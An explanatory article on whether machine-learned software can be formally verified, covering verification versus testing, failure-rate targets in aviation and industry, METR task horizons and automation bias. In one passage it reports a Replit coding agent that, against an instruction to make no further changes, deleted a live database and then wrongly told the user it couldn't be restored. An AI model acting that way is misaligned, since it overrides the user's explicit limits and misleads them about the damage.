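# Can machine-learned software be formally verified? Reliability in everyday and safety-critical computing

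## What reliability, verification and machine-learned software mean

Formal verification means proving mathematically that hardware or software meets a precise written statement of what it must do. Chip makers apply it to processor designs, and research groups have applied it to compilers and the cores of operating systems. In machine learning, engineers make software by fitting a large set of numbers to examples until the program's answers are good, instead of writing out the rules. Such software now detects obstacles for self-driving cars and helps diagnose disease. These systems are safety-critical, meaning their failure can kill, injure or cause severe damage. Before software is used in such systems, its makers normally have to produce strong evidence that it will hardly ever fail dangerously. The US National Academies concluded in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025)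 that machine learning introduces a level of uncertainty that calls for new approaches. Engineers disagree about what those approaches can achieve and whether proof has any part in them.

### Failure, reliability and safety

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The cause of a failure is a fault, which may lie dormant for a long time. A fault leads to a failure through an error, a wrong state inside the system that may or may not affect the service it delivers. Under this definition, a system can fail by violating its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, or must never do, for a stated set of inputs. Software that meets its specification can also fail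 if the specification described the job badly.

Reliability is continuity of correct service. Engineers measure it by the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation, per mile or per use, and a rate is meaningless without its unit. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. A system can be safe without being reliable. A train that stops in open country because its computer has crashed has failed its passengers, but *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a halting train as its example of a safe failure. An airliner's flight controls cannot stop and wait at cruising height, so they have to keep working for the aircraft to stay safe. Reliability doesn't guarantee safety either. An infusion pump that delivers exactly the dose on its settings, every hour for ten years, is reliable,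 but it is still dangerous if its designers set the upper limit too high.

### Testing, formal verification and validation

Take an aircraft with three altimeters. Any one of them may go wrong, so the flight software uses the middle of the three readings. A programmer writes:

```
def middle(a, b, c):
    if a <= b <= c or c <= b <= a: return b
    return a if b <= a <= c else c
```

If the second reading lies between the other two, the program returns it. Otherwise, it returns the first if that lies in the middle, and the third if not. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing each answer with the correct one. Three different readings can come in six orders, and the table gives one example of each, in thousands of feet.

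| Readings a, b, c | Correct middle | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | **1** |

A tester who tries only the first five rows finds no errors. The sixth answer is wrong by a thousand feet because the last line checks for b ≤ a ≤ c but not for c ≤ a ≤ b.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers. Here the specification could be that, for any three numbers, the result is one of them, one of the other two is no larger than it, and one is no smaller. Nobody can test all the possible triples, but a proof can cover them by reasoning about the order of the readings and ignoring their values. Every triple fits at least one of six orders. The proof succeeds for five of them and fails for the sixth, and the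 failed attempt yields a counterexample such as 2, 3, 1. Once the programmer adds the missing comparison, the proof succeeds for all six orders and therefore for every input.

Validation means checking whether the requirement was the right one. Suppose ice blocks two of the three altimeters, so that both keep showing 2,000 feet while the aircraft descends through 900. The repaired program correctly returns the middle reading, 2,000, and the proof still holds, but the crew have the wrong altitude. The specification called for the middle reading, but the crew needed the aircraft's actual height. Someone who knows how ice affects altimeters has to catch that error in the specification.

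How often the faulty version would fail in service is a separate matter again. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the quantity down for a trained classifier, and the formula works for any program:

$$\text{expected failures per use} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer on } x \text{ is wrong}] \times P(x)$$

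The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. P(x) is the probability that a use of the program brings the input x, and engineers call P the operational profile. If all six orders were equally likely, the altimeter program would fail once in six uses and testers would soon notice. If the third altimeter reads slightly high, the bad order may turn up once in a million readings, and a few thousand tests on that aircraft will almost certainly miss it. If a mechanic then swaps two instruments, the failure rate jumps even though the code hasn't changed. Test results hold only for the profile under which testers collected them, while a proof holds for every input the specification covers, however often it comes up.

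### What a neural network is once training ends

A learned component is a part of a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from written rules. *Learning Machine Learning* (Lewis and Denning, 2018) traces neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed computers made of simplified neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and switches on if the sum passes a threshold. In many current networks, a neuron instead outputs the sum unchanged if it is positive and outputs zero if it is negative. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the one before.

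Training sets the weights. Engineers collect examples with known answers, such as a million street photographs that people have labelled, but at no stage does anyone write a definition of a pedestrian. The engineers start from random weights, run a batch of photographs through the network and compute the loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction and takes the next batch. After many rounds, and what Lewis and Denning call an enormous amount of computation, the loss stops improving and the engineers freeze the weights.

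Training produces an ordinary program. It multiplies, adds and compares numbers using fixed constants, and the same input gives the same output. Ladkin (2017), in *Validating AI driven systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, pointed out that a "neural network" in practice usually means a simulation of one on a conventional computer. He recalled discussing how to verify such programs 25 years earlier. However, if a system goes on learning in service, its weights change each time, and an old proof does not apply to the new weights. A chatbot usually uses random numbers to choose its words, and a proof has to treat these as another input. The network on the engineers' workstation is also not quite the same as the one in the vehicle. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by the European aviation regulator and a company developing learned flight systems, makes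 it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network is moved to the operational hardware.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, work with a network small enough to print. Write σ for the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The network computes two outputs from two inputs:

$$z_1=\sigma(x_1+x_2), \qquad z_2=\sigma(x_1-x_2)$$
$$z_3=\sigma(z_1+3z_2), \qquad z_4=\sigma(-z_1+2z_2)$$
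$$y_1=z_3, \qquad y_2=-2z_3-z_4$$

The inputs 1 and 0 give the outputs 4 and −9. The first output is never smaller than the second, whatever the inputs. Testing could check this only for some pairs of inputs, but it can be proved for all of them. Both z₃ and z₄ come out of σ, so neither can be negative, which makes y₁ at least zero and y₂ at most zero. If the outputs are scores for two labels, the network never prefers the second label, so it is useless as a classifier even though it has a proved property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang put the general problem in the same form as for other software: a precondition on the inputs, a postcondition on the outputs, and the claim that every input meeting the precondition produces an output meeting the postcondition.

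So proof is possible in principle, and the question is which properties anybody can prove of a network large enough to be useful, and how much effort that takes. Here the signs of a few weights were enough for a proof. In large networks they rarely will be, and the general algorithms used instead need a lot of computation. Faults are also harder to correct in a network. A reader of the altimeter program can point to the missing comparison, but a neuron, as Bensalem and colleagues observe, has no clear meaning of the kind that a program variable has, so there is no line to correct. The usual repair is more training, which changes the weights and therefore the network that any earlier proof was about.

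### The argument against learned software in critical roles

The case against putting learned components in charge of anything critical runs in seven steps.

1. A critical function must fail less often than a very low stated rate.
2. Testing cannot show a rate that low.
3. So the function needs a proof.
4. A proof needs a specification.
5. Engineers use learned components for tasks where nobody can write one.
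6. Proof tools cannot handle networks of useful size.
7. So learned components cannot meet critical standards.

The argument depends partly on unstated assumptions. The call for proof follows only if tests and proofs are the only evidence there is, and the conclusion follows only if the learned component must provide the guarantee without help from the rest of the system. Either missing specifications or weak tools would be enough to block proof, so faster tools alone would not make it possible. "Specification" can also mean more than one thing here. A rule that a steering command must stay within a certain number of degrees is a partial specification, and anyone can write one like it, even if perhaps nobody can define a pedestrian.

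David Parnas, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of software engineering, has argued something close to this for decades. Parnas (1988) dismissed many celebrated AI techniques as ad hoc methods that would not lead to trustworthy products. His fullest statement is the *Communications of the ACM* column *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He explains that a heuristic program follows rules of thumb and does not always get the right answer. People can use rules of thumb because they notice when a rule suggests something stupid, but computers do not, so he wants them to run programs that somebody can show to be correct in every situation. Machine learning is heuristic by this definition and may fail in unusual situations. He has no objection to it where a wrong answer does no harm, as with a phone's voice assistant. He fears programs that almost always work,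 because people come to depend on them. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of a talk, Parnas (2018) gives the rule as using physics and mathematics to guarantee correctness and collected data to improve performance.

Parnas reaches that conclusion without relying on failure rates, and he would not grant that engineers need learned components. He thinks ordinary analysis can solve many of the problems that people hand to AI, and that it is often wiser to change the problem. In one of his stories, a robot could not find tools in a heap. The solution was to have the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away itself and remembered where. This is good advice for a factory but not for a public road, where nobody can make pedestrians report their positions. His remark that conventional algorithms outperform neural networks also now looks wrong. Bensalem and colleagues,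 who are not enthusiasts, justify using learning in critical systems partly because some functions are impossible to program. Parnas does accept a heuristic where the correctness of the result does not depend on it, for instance when it only speeds up a search, and a good deal of work on safety monitors and machine-written proofs fits this exception.

An experiment by Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun entered the debate in 2019. They had tested the part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving software that detects obstacles by lidar, a laser scanner. When they added ten random points outside the driving area to each scan, the system missed an obstacle on the road in 27 of 1,000 tests. In a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, they reported that a single added point was enough in 24 of those 27 cases, although a scan normally holds more than 100,000 points. The scans came from Apollo's own training data,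 so unfamiliar surroundings cannot explain the result. Zhou and Sun called this a case against mission-critical uses of machine learning, and Lewis and Denning agreed completely. Parnas replied that the danger exists wherever developers do not know precisely how their program behaves. He added that developers of safety-critical software are obliged to know this and rarely do, a standard that would rule out plenty of hand-written software too. The experiment shows that one network lacked one property, but leaves open whether someone could train a network that has the property and prove it. The 27 failures also occurred in deliberately altered scans, so they do not give a failure rate on the road.

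Bensalem and colleagues come closest to the steps about specification and tools. They hold that careful engineers can build conventional systems of ultra-high reliability because a specification is available. They think this is unlikely for learned models, partly because these lack a specification. They add that verifiers for neural networks can handle only a limited number of neurons or of varying inputs. Yet they do not conclude that learned components are unfit for critical work. They propose deriving statistical guarantees for the component and then extending them to the whole system. How far that helps depends on the rate in question, because a statistical guarantee still rests on samples, and according to the second step there will never be enough of them.

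Kwiatkowska and Zhang reject the conclusion more directly. They agree that high-stakes decisions need provable guarantees but deny that such guarantees are impossible for neural networks. Algorithms already provide them for individual decisions, but require so much computation that Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend the method for safety-critical and security-critical settings. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, disagree with the call for proof itself, because they consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. But SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems*, a report of a lecture by Sifakis, has him criticising car makers who treat a hundred million miles without an accident as sufficient evidence.

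Bloomfield and Rushby accept more of the argument than any of these but reject its conclusion. They argue that testing alone cannot show the very low failure rates that the most critical functions need. Assurance at that level takes a near-complete understanding of how a component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research programme that seeks mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems, is also speculative in their view. But they hold that the whole system has to meet the standard, and that simpler parts, which engineers can build and check conventionally, can guard the learned one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention tends to shift from the safe use of AI to safe AI, when they think it should shift in the other direction.

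## Why occasional failures are acceptable in everyday tools

People willingly use programs that go wrong every day. The argument against learned software starts from functions that must hardly ever fail, but most software doesn't have to be that reliable. A phone keyboard, for example, often suggests the wrong next word. The user sees the mistake before sending it, types the right word and loses perhaps half a second. The mistake affects nobody else, and anyone who finds the suggestions annoying can switch them off.

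People accept occasional failures in everyday tools because the harm is small, easy to notice and easy to undo. Someone also checks the result before anything depends on it, and the person harmed is the one who chose the tool. None of these conditions holds when an infusion pump delivers too much of a drug. The patient didn't choose the pump, may be asleep, and can't undo the dose.

The same error can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. If a translation app drops the word "nuts" from a menu, most diners will be unaffected, but one with a severe allergy may end up in hospital. Whether the app is reliable enough therefore depends on who uses it and for what.

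### The break-even failure rate

Let b be the benefit of a success and c the cost of a failure, each compared with not using the tool at all. If a fraction f of uses fail, the average use is worth

$$(1-f)\,b - f\,c$$

The tool is worth using while this is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for f gives the break-even failure rate:

$$f = \frac{b}{b+c}$$

Suppose each success saves ten cents' worth of time.

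| Cost of a failure | Break-even failure rate per use |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | about 17%, or 1 in 6 |
| $10 | about 1 in 100 |
| $10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 million | about 1 in 100 million |

The cost in the last row is close to the value US government agencies assign to a death when they weigh safety rules. The benefit is the same in every row, but the tolerable rate falls by a factor of about 17 million from the first row to the last.

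When failures differ in cost, c is their average cost, and a few expensive ones can account for most of it. If one in a thousand wrong translations costs $10,000 and the rest cost fifty cents each, the average is about $10.50, and the break-even rate drops from 17% to just under 1%. A user who has seen only the cheap failures may think the app is good enough when it isn't.

The formula also combines benefits and losses regardless of who receives them. If a company collects the ten cents and a stranger bears the loss, the company may accept a failure rate that the stranger would not. This is one reason regulators set numerical safety targets for critical systems instead of letting the maker decide what failure rate is acceptable.

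### What a check is worth

Users can tolerate a worse tool if they check its output. Let a check cost k per use and catch a fraction s of the failures, and suppose a caught failure costs nothing beyond the check and the lost benefit. The break-even rate becomes

$$f = \frac{b-k}{b+(1-s)\,c}$$

Suppose a tool provides a benefit of ten cents per use and a failure costs $10. Without checks, the tool is worth using if its failure rate stays below a limit of just under 1%. A check that costs two cents and catches 90% of failures raises that limit to about 7%. A check that costs the same but catches only 20% leaves the limit just under 1%, slightly lower than with no check.

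If a check costs as much as a success is worth, the top of the fraction is zero and no failure rate is low enough. A calculator, for example, saves no work if its user has to redo each sum by hand to trust it. Catching 90% of failures also does little when a failure would cost $10 million. It raises the highest acceptable failure rate from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 12.5 million, which is still far lower than any everyday program achieves.

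### Why companies don't buy more reliability

A maker could usually improve a tool that already beats its break-even rate, but the improvement may cost more than it is worth. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, explains that one more step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before, partly for spare machines and partly for engineers who would otherwise build features. It gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that answers 99.9% of requests. Raising this to 99.99% is a gain of 0.09 percentage points, worth $900. If the work costs more than that, the company loses money on it.

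Users may not notice when a reliable service becomes more reliable. A person whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so rarer service failures go unnoticed among connection errors.

The company applies this reasoning through an error budget. Managers set a target for the quarter, such as 99.999% of queries succeeding, and the remaining 0.001% is the budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of it. Developers can release new versions while some budget remains. Once it is used up, releases stop and the team works on testing and stability. Every release risks introducing new faults, so developers who want frequent releases have their own reason to test.

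Google treats a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a service that far exceeds it has given up features or money. Datadog's talk *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* credits this idea to Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability teams and held that 100% is almost always the wrong target. Targets also vary with the customer. Businesses that paid for Gmail and related tools typically got a promise of 99.9% per quarter, with penalties in the contract. YouTube got a lower target when Google bought it in 2006, because new features mattered more at that stage.

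An error budget works best for failures that monitoring software can detect. A request that times out counts against the budget, but a fluent wrong answer may not, because the server records the request as successful. Counting requests also hides differences in harm. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, Google considers it right to take the whole service down, even if that reduces availability.

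Companies use their contracts to pass much of the remaining risk to the user. Apple warns in its macOS licence that the software is unsuitable where errors could lead to death, injury or severe damage, such as in nuclear plants, aircraft navigation and life support. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 offer the service "as is", require users to evaluate the output for accuracy and limit the company's liability to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. Courts don't always enforce such clauses. British law, for example, does not let a trader exclude liability for a death caused by its negligence.

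### How much less a tool can do when it must succeed more often

The research organisation METR has measured how the length of task an AI model can do depends on the required success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it should do so four times in five. Both horizons use human time as a measure of difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

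| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 16 h or more | about 4 h |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. The newer model is therefore a much better tool for someone who checks everything and can tolerate frequent failure, but only slightly better for someone who needs four successes in five. The GPT-5 figures come from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which cites METR's report, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

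The estimates are rough, especially at the long end. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures in the table came out before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives that model 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the four hours for Claude Mythos Preview off the chart for an 80% success rate, and that figure may be somewhat high.

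Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate has nothing to do with reliable performance and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow along a similar trend. That may be right, but a 99% horizon could grow at the same pace as the 50% horizon and still remain ten times shorter.

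The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of the 99% horizon. If it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the two published horizons fix its slope. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon. By the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 2,600 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about seven seconds. That figure isn't reliable, since little data constrains the curve at that end, but it shows how quickly the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises.

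A user who knows which tasks a model is good at can get better results than the curve predicts. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and varied on the rest. Someone who could identify the first group in advance could rely on the model for those tasks. Repeated trials measure this consistency better than an average does. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that result would require a success rate of 91% per attempt. The 62.5% matters more to an analyst who has to produce the same figures every week.

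Newer models can complete longer tasks. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He gives no success rate. METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate, so we probably can't infer much from the one-week figure about which tasks the model can finish 80% of the time.

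Benchmark tasks also leave out the consequences of failure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes and that it can score all of them automatically. Success rates are lower in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate was 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. From these and similar data at Google, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's scale are more than thirty times longer. Part of that gap arises because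 METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the task, while a company's own experts work faster. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes an adjustment for vague or impossible assignments.

An agent that succeeds only 46% of the time can still be worth using. Suppose a finished task saves a researcher three hours, and the researcher can check the work in 30 minutes without error. By the formula with checking, the agent is worth using even if it fails 83% of the time. Now suppose the researcher misses one failure in five, and each missed failure wastes a 40-hour week. The limit falls to 23%, so an agent that fails 54% of the time wastes more time than it saves. The second case is plausible. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial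 human work to correct.

### When a billion people use the same tool

If a billion people use a program once a day and it fails once in a million uses, it fails for a thousand people every day. That alone doesn't make the failure rate unacceptable, because the benefits grow with the number of users too. As long as the failures are independent and each harms only the person using the program, the failure rate at which the harm equals the benefit is the same for a billion users as for one.

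Failures in widely used software are often correlated. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they crashed at the same time, including computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. A hospital can cope with one crashed computer because staff can use another. Google makes the same distinction when it asks whether a constant low rate of errors or an occasional outage of the whole site is worse for a service, even if both produce the same number of errors.

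A single user can reasonably ignore a one-in-100-million chance of serious injury per use, but a company whose product is used a billion times a day should expect ten such injuries daily, so it can't call any of them a freak accident. At that scale, the company can measure even a rate this low within weeks, provided that users notice the failures and report them. A manufacturer of flight controls can't rely on such reports, because it has to find the failures before the public does.

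### When users stop checking

A check is only useful if somebody pays attention, and people pay less attention to a tool that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this tendency in 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

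| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is close to s in the formula, the share of a tool's errors that the user catches. It is about 20% for inexperienced readers, the level at which the two-cent check in the earlier example was worthless. Even the very experienced readers missed more than half of the errors. The experiment put no patients at risk, and a tool whose suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases would be a poor product. However, a better product might well make readers less watchful, because it would give them fewer errors to practise on.

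This lends some support to Parnas's fear of programs that almost always work. Suppose a tool fails in 2% of uses and users catch 90% of the failures, so 0.2% of uses end in an uncaught failure. If the maker halves the failure rate to 1% but users relax and catch only 20% of failures, uncaught failures rise to 0.8% of uses, four times the earlier rate.

### Everyday tools in critical use

Many everyday tools end up in serious work without anyone deciding they are good enough for it. One example is OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. In a video caption, such errors are mostly a nuisance. But in October 2024, the Associated Press reported that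 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, although OpenAI had advised against using the model in high-risk settings. The 1% figure comes from other recordings, so it is not a failure rate for Nabla's tool. Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, for what the company said were data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the notes could not check it against the recording.

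Two law firms could have checked the citations in a brief they filed in 2025, but no one at either firm did. The brief, filed in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, drew on AI research tools. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked the cases up, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,100. A search would have exposed an invented case in a minute, and checking every citation would have caught nearly all the errors. The harm also fell partly on the court and the other side, who had not chosen the tool. Since then, one legal benchmark has begun giving a zero on its main measure to work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK.

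Coding agents can do damage before anyone has a chance to review their actions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. Although he had told it to make no further changes, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the product would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one. The next mistake of this kind would then destroy a test copy, though the model was no less likely to make one.

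## The failure rates critical systems require, and how far testing can show them

Replit could change its product after customers discovered its agent's mistakes, but the maker of a flight-control computer has to produce convincing evidence that it is reliable before passengers fly. For functions like flight control, regulators require failure rates so low that testing can't show whether a system meets them.

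### Where the targets come from

European and US regulators classify the possible failures of an airliner's systems by their worst effect. Their guidance on rule 25.1309 for large aeroplanes gives a maximum average probability for each class.

| Class | Typical worst effect | Maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
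| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure, usually written 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from accident records and a rough assumption about how many ways an aircraft can fail catastrophically. In the past there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. If a thousand aircraft of one type each fly 100,000 hours, a failure at this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at all. Regulators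 also rule out designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Factories, power plants and railways use IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, or standards based on it. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use | Failures per demand, in rare use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 in 100,000 | below 1 in 10 |
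| 2 | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 100 |
| 3 | below 1 in 10 million | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | below 1 in 100 million | below 1 in 10,000 |

The right-hand column applies to equipment that waits for an emergency, such as a valve that shuts down an overheating reactor in a chemical plant. Suppose the reactor overheats once in ten years and the owner will accept one explosion in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which calls for level 3.

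### Why software seldom gets a rate of its own

All these figures apply to a whole function, such as braking, including its hardware and software. Designers can estimate the hardware's failure rate by running a thousand relays and counting how many burn out, but software doesn't wear out. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli observed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive at random.

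A program has a failure rate only for a given operational profile, and no handbook lists it. Under IEC 61508, designers calculate a rate for random hardware failures, but they address design mistakes, including those in software, by following development methods that are stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Aviation has a similar arrangement, and under its software standard, DO-178C, a program's assigned level is not a failure rate.

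This qualifies the first step of the argument against learned software. Critical functions must meet stated failure rates, but regulators have accepted plenty of hand-written code without a measurement showing that the code itself met one. They relied on evidence about how engineers had developed and checked it. A learned component would need comparably strong evidence, and most existing methods for producing such evidence assume that someone can read the code.

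### How long a test has to run

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below λ needs a test long enough that a program failing at λ would get through it only 5% of the time:

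$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

| Rate to show, per hour | Hours without a failure | One machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A thousand machines running continuously would still need 342 years without a failure to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The world's airliners together fly very roughly 100 million hours a year, so if they all carried the same software, they would need about 30 years without a failure to show the same rate.

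A program can also meet the target and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, it has only a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure. Even a program ten times better would fail the test about one time in four. After a single failure, the tester needs 4.7 billion hours in total instead of 3 billion, assuming nobody changes the program. If someone repairs it, the repaired version is strictly a new program, and the tester must start counting hours again from zero.

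### Debugging records, faster tests and redundant versions

Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid this problem. One was to predict how reliable a program will become from the record of past repairs, as engineers sometimes do. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the rate needed for a ten-hour flight after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

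Running tests faster than real time works better, provided the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could show an extremely low failure rate in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to cut. The shutdown valve is much easier to test. Showing that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, the threshold for level 4, takes 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, or three weeks of testing at a minute each. So testing can show the required rate for some critical functions, as long as the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and the testers can tell when the response is wrong.

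Hardware designers reach very low failure rates by duplicating parts. Software engineers have tried the same approach by having separate teams write three programs from one specification and using a voter to select the majority answer. The voted answer is wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each program fails with probability p per run and the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 3p² per run. If p is one in a million and the system runs once a second, it has about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

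Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why independence is unlikely. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to go wrong on the same ones. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two teams working separately produce programs that both fail on a random input with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a new program has a 10% chance of failing on each of them and never fails on the rest. Each program fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in 10,000.

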